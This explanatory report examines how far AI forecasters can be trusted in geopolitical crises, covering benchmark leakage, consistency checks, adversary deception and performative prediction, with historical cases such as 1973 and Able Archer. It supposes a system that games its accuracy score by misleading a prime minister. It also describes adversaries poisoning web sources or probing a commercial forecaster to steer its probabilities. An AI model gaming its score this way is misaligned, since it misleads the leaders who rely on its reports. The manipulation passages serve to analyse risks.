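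Many developers look for leakage by comparing scores before and after the training date. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after training, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of them still did significantly better on the older of these questions, because a model's general knowledge gets out of date. Equal scores before and after the training date don't prove that a test is free of leakage either.

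Their mathematics explains why leakage is worst for the crises that leaders care about most. Suppose an honest forecast gave a war a 10% chance and the war happened, for a Brier score of 0.81. If a faint memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, the score falls to 0.20. Half a memory has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, leakage improves the score by

*b* × *w*(2 − *w*),

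where *b* is the honest Brier score and *w* is how far the memory pulls the forecast towards the truth, from 0 to 1. If a crisis ended peacefully, as everyone expected, *b* is close to zero and a memory is worth almost nothing. The gain is greatest for surprises that later filled the newspapers, so a model that "predicts" the 1973 war in a backtest has proved very little.

An experiment by Zhang and Stadie supported the theory. They trained two copies of a model on the same articles about 988 forecasting questions, but left the outcomes out of one copy's articles. With 64 articles per question, including the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

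They could also detect some leakage in commercial models by comparing them with a clean reference, such as forecasts other models had made before the events. They found one suspicious jump in accuracy, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's training cutoff. In a separate comparison with two other models, neither GPT-5.5 nor three other leading models showed a significant jump at their own cutoffs. But that test could have missed a jump smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, which is enough to change a ranking.

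#### What the search engine returns

A forecaster that searches the web can find an answer that was not in its model's training data. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) set Google to return only pages from before each of 393 questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after that date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%. All these figures are approximate, because a language model rated the pages and its ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

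On 93 questions with leaks, a model had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read the pages with the most revealing leaks. With clean pages it scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. A buyer who saw only the first score would have thought the model an excellent forecaster.

Many leaks are hard to spot. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database from 2017 that its owners kept updating until 2023, and a 2016 article beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch. For a question about a US–Iran war by 2024, it returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that listed no war. Even a page with no later facts can be a leak if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology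 institute.

Better filters reduce leaks but do not eliminate them. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added a separate model that checks every search result for later information before the forecaster reads it. In the paper's audit, 1.37% of the results that passed this check still contained such information. Forecasters could read up to 20 results per question, and if leaks were independent, a forecaster that read all 20 would have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak. Some leaks would be harmless, but a single sentence could be enough to give away a surprise attack. A stored copy of the web from before the event would be safer.

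#### How developers choose the questions

A question's inclusion in a backtest can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

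Questions written from old news reports have a related flaw, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Maro's staff would face the same problem if they took past naval crises from history books. Those books devote chapters to build-ups that led to war and omit many that didn't. A system tested on them would learn to expect too many wars.

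### What the partial remedies can establish

#### Registering forecasts in advance

A system can be tested on events that haven't happened yet, so it can't have read their outcomes. If an independent body stores each forecast with its date and the exact version of the system, and the vendor can't withdraw bad forecasts, neither leaked outcomes nor later editing can affect the test.

Registration doesn't make crises more common, though. After two years Maro might hold registered forecasts for ten naval crises that all ended peacefully. The chance of ten peaceful endings is 82% if each crisis had a 2% risk of turning violent, and 35% if the risk was 10%.

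#### Short-term indicators

Maro could also ask the system about events that would come before a blockade and whose outcomes would be known within weeks, such as whether Velania will charter extra fuel tankers this month or close part of the strait to shipping. By asking such questions frequently, Maro would learn fairly quickly whether the system detects preparations and gives them sensible probabilities.

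They don't test the step from preparation to attack. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that Velania charters the tankers. It puts the chance of a blockade at 40% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't, for a total of

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2% ≈ 13%.

A long record of indicators can confirm that the system's 30% forecasts are reliable. But if the 40% chance that these preparations lead to a crisis should have been 10%, the total probability of a crisis would be about 4%. Asking more questions about tankers would never reveal that mistake, because a country that is only bluffing may make all the same preparations.

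#### Checking for contradictions

Staff can check forecasts for contradictions without waiting for any outcome. Suppose a system gives a blockade a 25% chance within 30 days and, when asked separately, a 20% chance within 90 days. These can't both be right, because any blockade in the first 30 days also falls within the 90. At the system's odds, someone could bet against a blockade within 30 days and on one within 90, and make a profit whatever Velania did. Economists call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and the size of the guaranteed profit measures how badly the forecasts conflict.

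Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, and for some rules the correlation was above 0.9. The method also works for distant events, and the researchers published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models on consistency and on accuracy, and found a similar correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. However, their questions were all about share prices, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the contradictions ten times worse.

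The result also depends on how strict the consistency checks are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple ones. A forecaster can also be consistent but wrong. A system that always gives a blockade a 0% chance and no blockade a 100% chance will pass every consistency check, and its error will show only if a blockade happens.

Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several methods on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1:

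| Method | Measured contradictions | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the probabilities to the nearest consistent set | All removed | −2.8% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | All removed | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | Most removed | −9.3% |
| Average ten runs of the original forecaster | About half removed | −6.6% |

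Just asking the same question ten times therefore produced much of the best method's gain. Contradictions are a good reason to distrust a system, but their absence is only weak evidence that the probability it gives for war is right.

#### Testing on obscure conflicts

Models have memorised less about little-reported conflicts, so these conflicts better test whether a model can forecast from evidence. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and the models received only the country's name and the dates.

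In the seven countries with the least English-language coverage relative to the amount of violence, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four with the most, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The models seem to have labelled countries as violent or stable without distinguishing one month from another. A simple statistical model that used recent violence but not the country's name did better overall.

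The comparison was uneven because the statistical model had figures that the language models lacked. But when Nemkova gave the language models recent counts of violent events, their overall scores got worse. Neither language model could search the web, so the result is weak evidence about the best current forecasters. It is still a warning that a system can seem to understand a conflict when it has only learned the country's reputation. A system that passed such a test would show that it can follow changes in violence, but not that it can predict a blockade by a country at peace.

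#### Scoring by topic and horizon

An overall average can hide large differences between subjects. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 25 questions in each of six categories. GPT-5 was right on 84% of the geopolitical questions but 52% of those on sport. With only 25 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the geopolitical score runs from about 65% to 94%. If most of the answers were no, a system that always answered no might have done as well. Dividing the 25 questions into short, medium and long horizons would leave about eight in each group.

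Their Brier scores are less useful. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its answers had matched its probabilities, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. In their examples, the confidence given with a "no" sometimes seems to mean the chance of yes and sometimes the chance of no. A government that wants scores by topic will have to check details like these and will need many more questions.

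### From ordinary questions to a crisis without precedent

Maro's prime minister may know that a system has done well on hundreds of questions about elections, prices and treaties. She has to decide how much that record should count in a crisis unlike anything those questions covered.

A good record on ordinary questions deserves some weight when judging forecasts of rare crises. Even an unprecedented crisis has many ordinary parts, such as how fast ships can refuel or how long a parliament takes to approve a war budget. Habits like checking the deadline, finding a base rate and not exaggerating are useful on any subject. Superforecasters earned their reputation by answering questions about many countries they had no special expertise in. Human experts have no better record on unprecedented crises, since wars are just as rare for them, and an AI system can at least answer thousands of test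 questions in a few days.

Paleka and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that success on forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. Betting sites favour subjects such as sport and American politics, and few of their questions involve a leader who is hiding his plans. A system that can tell a 40% chance from a 60% chance may still be unable to tell 0.5% from 2%. Base rates also require comparable cases, and a crisis without precedent has none that everyone would accept.

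The objections apply more strongly to the forecast as a whole than to its parts. A system's good record should carry over to the parts of a crisis that resemble questions it has already answered, if it has the same kind of evidence about them. A poor record on ordinary questions is a good reason to reject a system, because it is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

In the earlier example, the system gave a 40% chance that Velania would use force at sea, a 60% chance that it would then choose a blockade, and an 80% chance that the blockade would last three days. The 80% depends largely on ships, fuel and weather, so a good record on practical questions is a reason to trust it. The other two figures depend on choices the president will make in private, and success in tournaments is very weak evidence about those. If the 40% could be anything from 5% to 60%, the chance of a three-day blockade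 runs from about 2% to 29%. Better evidence about the president could narrow that range, but correctly forecasting more elections would not provide that evidence.

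## What happens when the adversary changes, deceives or reacts?

A forecast relies on evidence that has accompanied similar behaviour in the past. Velania's leaders can make that evidence less reliable by adopting new aims, or by hiding or faking it. If Maro acts on the forecast, they can also respond to that action, which changes the probability the forecast was meant to estimate.

### When past conduct stops being a guide

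Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Aman, Israel's military intelligence service, had rated war unlikely until that morning, though *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes its information on enemy moves as ample and accurate. Aman's mistake was to rely on an assumption that Israelis now call "the concept". The Wilson Quarterly (2014) explains that Aman believed Egypt would not go to war until it had both long-range aircraft able to destroy the Israeli Air Force and Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt.

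That condition made sense for a war to recover the whole Sinai peninsula. But President Anwar Sadat had settled on a smaller war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land protected by its own anti-aircraft missiles. He could do that without the aircraft. Egypt's aims had changed, but Aman was still watching for the weapons that the old aims required.

New evidence made little difference. Just before the attack, Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, reported that 11 Soviet transport planes had flown to Egypt and that most Soviet ships had left Alexandria, which he called very rare. According to Ynetnews, he thought the Soviets might fear an Israeli attack, fear an Arab one, or have fallen out with their allies. The second explanation pointed to war, but he still concluded that war was extremely unlikely.

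The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions whether the concept was solely to blame, and points out that planners need working assumptions. Planners do need them, because no one can interpret a ship's departure without some idea of why ships depart. But an agency can write down in advance what evidence would make it abandon an assumption.

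Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 surprised many European officials and Russia specialists, even though they could see the troops massing. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 quickly and with few losses, and in the spring of 2021 it had massed troops near Ukraine without invading. A full invasion also looked irrational, because the force was small for a country of about 40 million people. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde soon afterwards that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. American and British agencies, which reportedly had intelligence on Russia's plans, predicted the invasion, but many officials in both countries wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

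The French were largely right about how much a war would harm Russia, but their forecast failed because Vladimir Putin apparently expected a short war that would do Russia little harm. An AI system that had read every published study of the Russian army might have made the same mistake. Rhombus Power's reported success can't show otherwise unless we can also see its forecasts from April 2021.

#### Allowing for a break with the past

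A forecaster can include the possibility that the old pattern no longer holds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Velania's leaders have adopted new aims. If they haven't, the chance of a blockade in the next 90 days is 1%, and if they have, it is 30%. The total is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2.5%.

About 60% of the danger comes from the 5% chance that Velania's history has become a poor guide. That 5% is therefore the most important number in the forecast, but records of Velania's past behaviour contain almost no information about it. A model fitted only to those records would in effect set it at zero.

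Human analysts tend to do the same. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, warns that analysts who look for one firm conclusion are likely to underestimate change, because predicting that tomorrow will be like today always feels safest. They also tend to assume that the adversary thinks as they do. The board recommended giving each major interpretation one weight for the probability that it is correct and another for the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

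Suppose Maro faces a 90% chance that Velania's fleet is only exercising and a 10% chance that it is preparing a blockade. Preparing for a blockade that never comes would waste $20 million, while ignoring a real one would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $18 million if the government prepares and $100 million if it doesn't. The government should therefore prepare, even though a blockade is the less likely interpretation, and it would have missed this if the report had given only the most likely one.

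#### Do AI systems update faster?

An AI system can read a report of departing ships within minutes, at any hour, in any major language. This is an advantage over an analyst who sees the report the next morning, but it doesn't mean the system will give the report the right weight.

In the example above, suppose the families of Velania's diplomats suddenly leave Maro. If such a departure is ten times as likely when Velania's aims have changed as when they haven't, the chance of new aims rises from 5% to about 34%, and the chance of a blockade from 2.5% to 11%. A forecaster who finds an innocent explanation, and treats the departure as only twice as likely under new aims, would put the chance of a blockade at just under 4%. Zeira had the news in time but gave it too little weight, and a forecaster that reads the news faster could make the same mistake.

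ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup don't show whether AI systems handle surprises better than people, because the human forecasters updated less often than a program can. A useful test would record forecasts from both groups every day and compare them in the days after a surprise. It would have to penalise overreaction as well as delay, because a system that raised the probability of war to 60% at every unusual ship movement would also have given early warning of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973.

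### When the adversary fakes the evidence

Egypt covered its preparations with a military exercise. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, found that the exercise had misled the Israeli army. On the last full day before the war, Aman's summary still rated the probability of an attack as low and even "lower than low". The Soviet Union had used the same cover in 1968, when Warsaw Pact exercises helped it move troops into Czechoslovakia.

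Exercises work well against any forecaster that learns from frequencies. A common rule for estimating a probability from a few cases is

(attacks + 1) / (exercises + 2).

After 20 exercises without an attack, the rule gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5%, that the next one hides an attack. After 40, it gives about 2%. An adversary planning a surprise has good reason to hold more exercises, so the estimate can fall even as an attack becomes more likely.

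A known indicator also loses value when the adversary starts to manipulate it. Suppose Velania learns which signs trigger the warning system described earlier. It hides half of them before a real blockade, which cuts detection from 90% to 45%, and stages enough of them in quiet months to raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. If the monthly risk of a blockade is still 1%, the chance of a blockade after an alarm falls from about 8% to 1.5%, while the chance after a month without an alarm is 0.8%. The alarm is now almost worthless, but the vendor's test results on old data still show 90% detection.

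Some evidence is harder to fake than other evidence. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, looked for "objective" signs of Western war preparations that would be difficult to manipulate, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive. The same reasoning applies to Velania. It can easily plant a rumour that its sailors have lost their leave, but to fake a shortage of merchant tankers it would have to hire the tankers. It also can't hide all the ships it needs for a blockade, though it can disguise their purpose. Deception is therefore easiest about what the president intends, which is also where forecasts are weakest.

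If Maro uses a commercial AI forecaster, Velania may be able to buy the same product. Velanian officials could then ask it about the coming crisis, see which reports it relies on, and adjust their public statements until the probability it gives stays low. They couldn't do that with an analyst in Maro's intelligence service unless they had recruited her.

#### False text in the sources

Language-model forecasters search the web, so an adversary can try to influence them by publishing there. Web publishers have already influenced chatbots this way, whether or not they intended to. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported testing ten leading chatbots on false stories spread by the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time.

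An audit published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found much less repetition. It suggested that the chatbots cited such sites mainly when reliable sources had published little on the subject. That is reassuring for most topics but less so for Maro, where a few planted articles on a minor port could make up most of the search results. Neither test measured the effect on forecasts, so it is unclear how much false text would change a forecast's probability.

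Running the forecaster several times gives little protection against deception if every run uses the same false report, or copies of it on different websites. Staff need to know how many sources are independent, which is often hard even for a person to establish.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

An adversary's reaction changes its plan, whereas deception changes only the evidence. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict, usually because people base decisions on it. For example, a forecast of a bank run can prompt depositors to withdraw their money.

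The simplest model of this is

p = a + b × f,

where *f* is the forecast the government acts on and *p* is the resulting probability of the event. The number *a* is the probability if the government acts as though the forecast were zero, and *b* is how strongly the adversary's response to the government's actions raises or lowers it. A forecast is *self-consistent* if acting on it produces exactly the probability it stated, so that *p* = *f*. Solving for *f* gives

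f = a / (1 − b).

With *a* = 0.10, the self-consistent forecast is 20% if *b* = 0.5 and about 7% if *b* = −0.5. A forecaster can reach either by trial and error, starting at 10% and replacing each forecast with the probability that it produced:

| Forecast | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 15% | 5% |
| Third | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Fourth | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Eventually | 20% | 6.7% |

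With *b* = 0.5, the forecast partly fulfils itself. Maro sees the danger and invites an allied fleet, and Velania decides to act before the fleet arrives. In 100 such crises there would be 20 blockades, ten of them only because Maro acted on the forecast. The forecaster would have a perfect record, because it gave a 20% chance and 20% of the crises led to a blockade. If *b* were 0.9, the only forecast that would match the outcomes it helped cause would be 100%.

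With *b* = −0.5, acting on the forecast makes the predicted event less likely, as in the self-negating prophecy described earlier. If the forecast puts the risk of a blockade at 10% and Maro responds by filling its fuel tanks, a blockade becomes less useful and the risk falls to 5%. If the government then dismisses the forecast as alarmist and stops preparing, the risk returns to 10%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a self-consistent forecast *performatively stable* and work out when repeated retraining will reach one. Developers usually respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining on newer data. In the first column of the table, every round of retraining would look like a correction, even though the earlier forecasts had helped to cause the extra danger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor brings about can't show that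 it was the wrong one to use.

A stable forecast may not be the one with the best Brier score either, because a forecaster can also improve its score by making the event easier to predict. In this model the expected score is

a + (b − 2a)f + (1 − 2b)f²,

which gives these results:

| a | b | Self-consistent forecast (Brier score) | Best-scoring forecast (Brier score) | Real chance after the best-scoring forecast |
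|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 20% (0.16) | 0% (0.10) | 10% |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | 6.7% (0.06) | 17.5% (0.04) | about 1% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 90% (0.09) | 100% (0.05) | 95% |

In the first two rows, a system that optimised only its score would mislead the prime minister but happen to make her country safer. In the third, it would tell her a blockade was certain, which would make one more likely. Training on resolved questions doesn't teach a system to do this, because its forecasts had no effect on those outcomes. The risk would arise if developers trained a system on the results of crises in which governments had acted on its advice.

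In practice, the hardest part is estimating *b*. If 20% of crises end in a blockade, *a* could be 20% with no reaction, or 10% with *b* = 0.5, and the record would look the same. The sign of *b* also depends on what the government does. Storing extra fuel threatens nobody, but an allied fleet might deter Velania or provoke it. A single probability doesn't show which response by Maro it is based on, so the prime minister needs to know that too.

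### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

RYAN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet attempt to detect a surprise Western strike before it came. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, presented it to senior KGB officers in May 1981. The name covers both a computer model of the balance of power and a search by officers in many countries for signs of attack.

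The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives the fullest account of the computer model. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. It set American power at 100 and measured Soviet power against it:

- 70 gave the Soviet Union a comfortable margin.
- 60 was enough to be safe from a first strike.
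- 45 was the Soviet score by 1984.
- 40 was the danger line, below which the KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security.

These scores couldn't show whether Washington intended to attack. KGB analysts had assumed from the start that a decisive American lead might tempt Washington to do so. Aman had made the reverse assumption about Egypt, that it would not go to war without certain weapons. Both judged intentions by strength, which is easier to measure. The board found it unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, and knew of no contingency plans based on the model's results.

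The search for signs of attack produced a catalogue of 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes it using the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Officers were to watch for full car parks at the White House, changes at blood banks and the mass slaughter of cattle. Some of these were based on how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. By 1986 the Stasi claimed to cover 226 of the 292 indicators. If each had a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, its officers would have found four or five a month on average, even with no attack in preparation. Fischer found no sign that the two services had weighted the indicators numerically or decided how many would amount to a warning.

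Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said the reporting rules made matters worse. Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. A modern staff could recreate this problem by telling an AI system to search for signs of a blockade every morning and treating the number of signs it finds as a measure of danger.

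Western deception may have added to the alarm. The advisory board quotes an FBI finding that some American double agents had passed on material that could be read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack. Stasi records show that the KGB worried about being deceived, but an indicator system can't easily distinguish planted documents from genuine ones.

#### What historians dispute

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute, lists features that might have alarmed Moscow, including new release procedures and a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers during the wider series of exercises. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. By one account, RYAN had led Soviet leaders to believe that the exercise might be cover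 for a real attack, and the world came close to nuclear war.

American assessments differed from the beginning. In 1984 the intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board concluded in 1990 that this was far too confident and that the fear had been genuine. A study published by the CIA (1997) judged genuine fear closer to the truth than propaganda. Benjamin Fischer, who wrote that study, later said in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that he and others had been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of the KGB cables, and that the Stasi files allowed a more balanced view.

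In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles rejects the near-war account altogether. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. Barely a month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The services did not settle the list of indicators until 1986. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters, and the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. The claim that RYAN raised an alarm over Able Archer rests mainly on Gordievsky's memory of a telegram that no one has found in the archives.

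Miles has the stronger case on the exercise, because his evidence comes from the side whose fears are in dispute. His account of RYAN as a research project is harder to reconcile with the board's description of a working model that sent the Politburo monthly reports. They may be describing different parts of RYAN, but the KGB's archives remain closed. There is better evidence that Soviet leaders had a broader fear that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage. The Soviet navy cut the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours in 1980 to 20 minutes by the mid-1980s. However, Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that Washington was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

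The American response to the Soviet alert matters whichever account is right. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces increase their readiness and advised against matching it. In the equation above, he kept *b* close to zero. If the Soviets feared an attack, an American alert would have seemed to confirm it, and if they didn't, an alert would have gained nothing. The advisory board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had warned them that the Soviets might be afraid.

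## How do machine-made scenarios change a leader's judgement?

A scenario in which Moscow feared an American attack might have helped American officers in Europe understand the Warsaw Pact alert of November 1983, but nobody had shown them one. An AI system can now write dozens of such scenarios in a few minutes. However, reading a scenario can also make the events in it seem more likely, even if it contains no evidence about them. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, though not yet with machine-written scenarios.

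### A chain of likely steps

The scenario given to Maro's prime minister has five steps. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| Velania's coastguard starts inspecting merchant ships | 70% |
| A patrol boat collides with one of them | 49% |
| Velania declares a "customs quarantine" | 34% |
| Its patrols stay for two weeks | 24% |
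| Maro's power stations run short of fuel | 17% |

Nothing in the story seems far-fetched to her, because at every point the next event is more likely than not. Yet the whole story has only a 17% chance. For it to have an even chance, each step would need a chance of about 87%. If she asked the system for more detail and it added five more steps at 70% each, the chance would fall below 3%, although she might well find the longer version more convincing.

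The 17% is the chance that this whole scenario happens. A fuel shortage in Maro is more likely than that because it could have other causes, such as Velania mining the strait or a tanker company deciding the trip is too dangerous. If all the other causes together add 10 percentage points, the chance of a shortage is 27%. A minister who multiplied the probabilities and then dismissed the danger to the power stations would be making a different mistake by ignoring those other causes.

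In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the error of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which they called the *conjunction fallacy*. People often make this error, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

Their most relevant test took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be completely suspended that year. The typical answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. The second scenario is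 a special case of the first, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely.

Both probabilities are small, but a threefold error can still change a decision. If a crisis would cost $1 billion, a government could justify spending up to $1.4 million on a safeguard that fully prevents it at the first probability, and up to $4.7 million at the second.

A motive can make an event seem more likely, just as the invasion of Poland did for the break in relations by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a description of a meek businessman with a smuggling conviction and asked them to rank what the police might find out about him. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, even though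 this excludes killings for any other reason. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive tended to have this effect if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not the first one a reader would have thought of.

A language model can easily produce motives that make a scenario sound more likely. For example, a blockade sounds more likely when the simulated president ordering it fears a rival in his own party, even if the model invented the rival.

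Critics of this research have a fair point about how the questions are worded. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, a dispute that Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

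Maro's staff could use this by asking in how many of 100 crises like this one Velania would declare a quarantine, and in how many it would declare one after a collision. They would have to ask both questions, because someone who sees only one version has no contradiction to notice. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one, as does a leader who receives a single polished scenario.

### Imagining an event

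A story may make an event seem more likely even if it gives no clever motive for it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. Carter did win, but imagining his victory had given the students no better reason to expect it.

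In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining it had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event made about the same predictions as those who only pictured it. Carroll attributes the results to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. On this account, a cause or motive may make an event seem more likely partly by making it easier to picture.

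Imagining an event can also influence what people do. In a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Subscribing to cable is very different from calling up reserves, but both experiments suggest that the prime minister's view could change without her learning anything new about Velania.

A leader's judgement also depends on which scenarios her staff show her. Writing a good scenario used to take an analyst days, so a minister might have seen one or two. Now a staff officer can generate 20 in a morning and pass on the three most gripping. If those are the only three that end in war, the minister will see none of the 17 that end peacefully. This can happen even if the model is not biased towards war.

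### Listing the ways it could happen

Suppose the prime minister thinks there is a 15% chance that Velania will attack Maro this year. Her staff then ask an AI system how an attack might begin, and she gives each answer a probability:

- a blockade: 10%
- a landing on a small outer island: 8%
- missile strikes on the main port: 7%
- an invasion of the main island: 5%

An attack can begin in only one of these ways, so the chances add up to 30%, twice her original estimate. She has received no new intelligence, and the two figures can't both be right. The 15% might be too low because she had forgotten about the outer island, or the 30% might be too high because each possibility looked more serious once she saw it written down.

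Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description brings a certain amount of *support* to mind, meaning the apparent strength of the evidence for it, and

judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative).

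*Unpacking* a description, by listing the possibilities it contains, usually increases its support. Before the prime minister saw the list, an attack had a support of 15 and no attack had 85. Suppose the list doubles the support for an attack to 30. If she now gives a single probability for an attack of any kind, it will be 30/115, or about 26%.

The same effect can also lower her estimate of war. Her staff could list ways for the year to end without an attack, such as a long exercise, a trade deal or a quarrel among Velania's admirals. If this doubled the support for peace to 170, her estimate would return to 30/200, or 15%. The support might not double in practice, but a briefing that divides war into four scenarios and leaves peace as a single one will tend to make war seem more likely.

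#### Evidence from doctors

Some of the clearest evidence that experts judge possibilities more likely when they are listed separately comes from medicine. In an experiment reported in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Those three and the new "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", so the totals should have been equal. But the first group's total was 50% and the second's was 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

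In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians each judged one possible outcome for a man with a heart attack. The average answers were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so consistent answers would have added up to 100%. A separate experiment with 149 medical students tested whether people overestimate the chance of any outcome they are asked about. One group put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another put his chance of dying there at 21%. These add up to 99%, so the inconsistency seems to arise when one description covers several possibilities without listing them.

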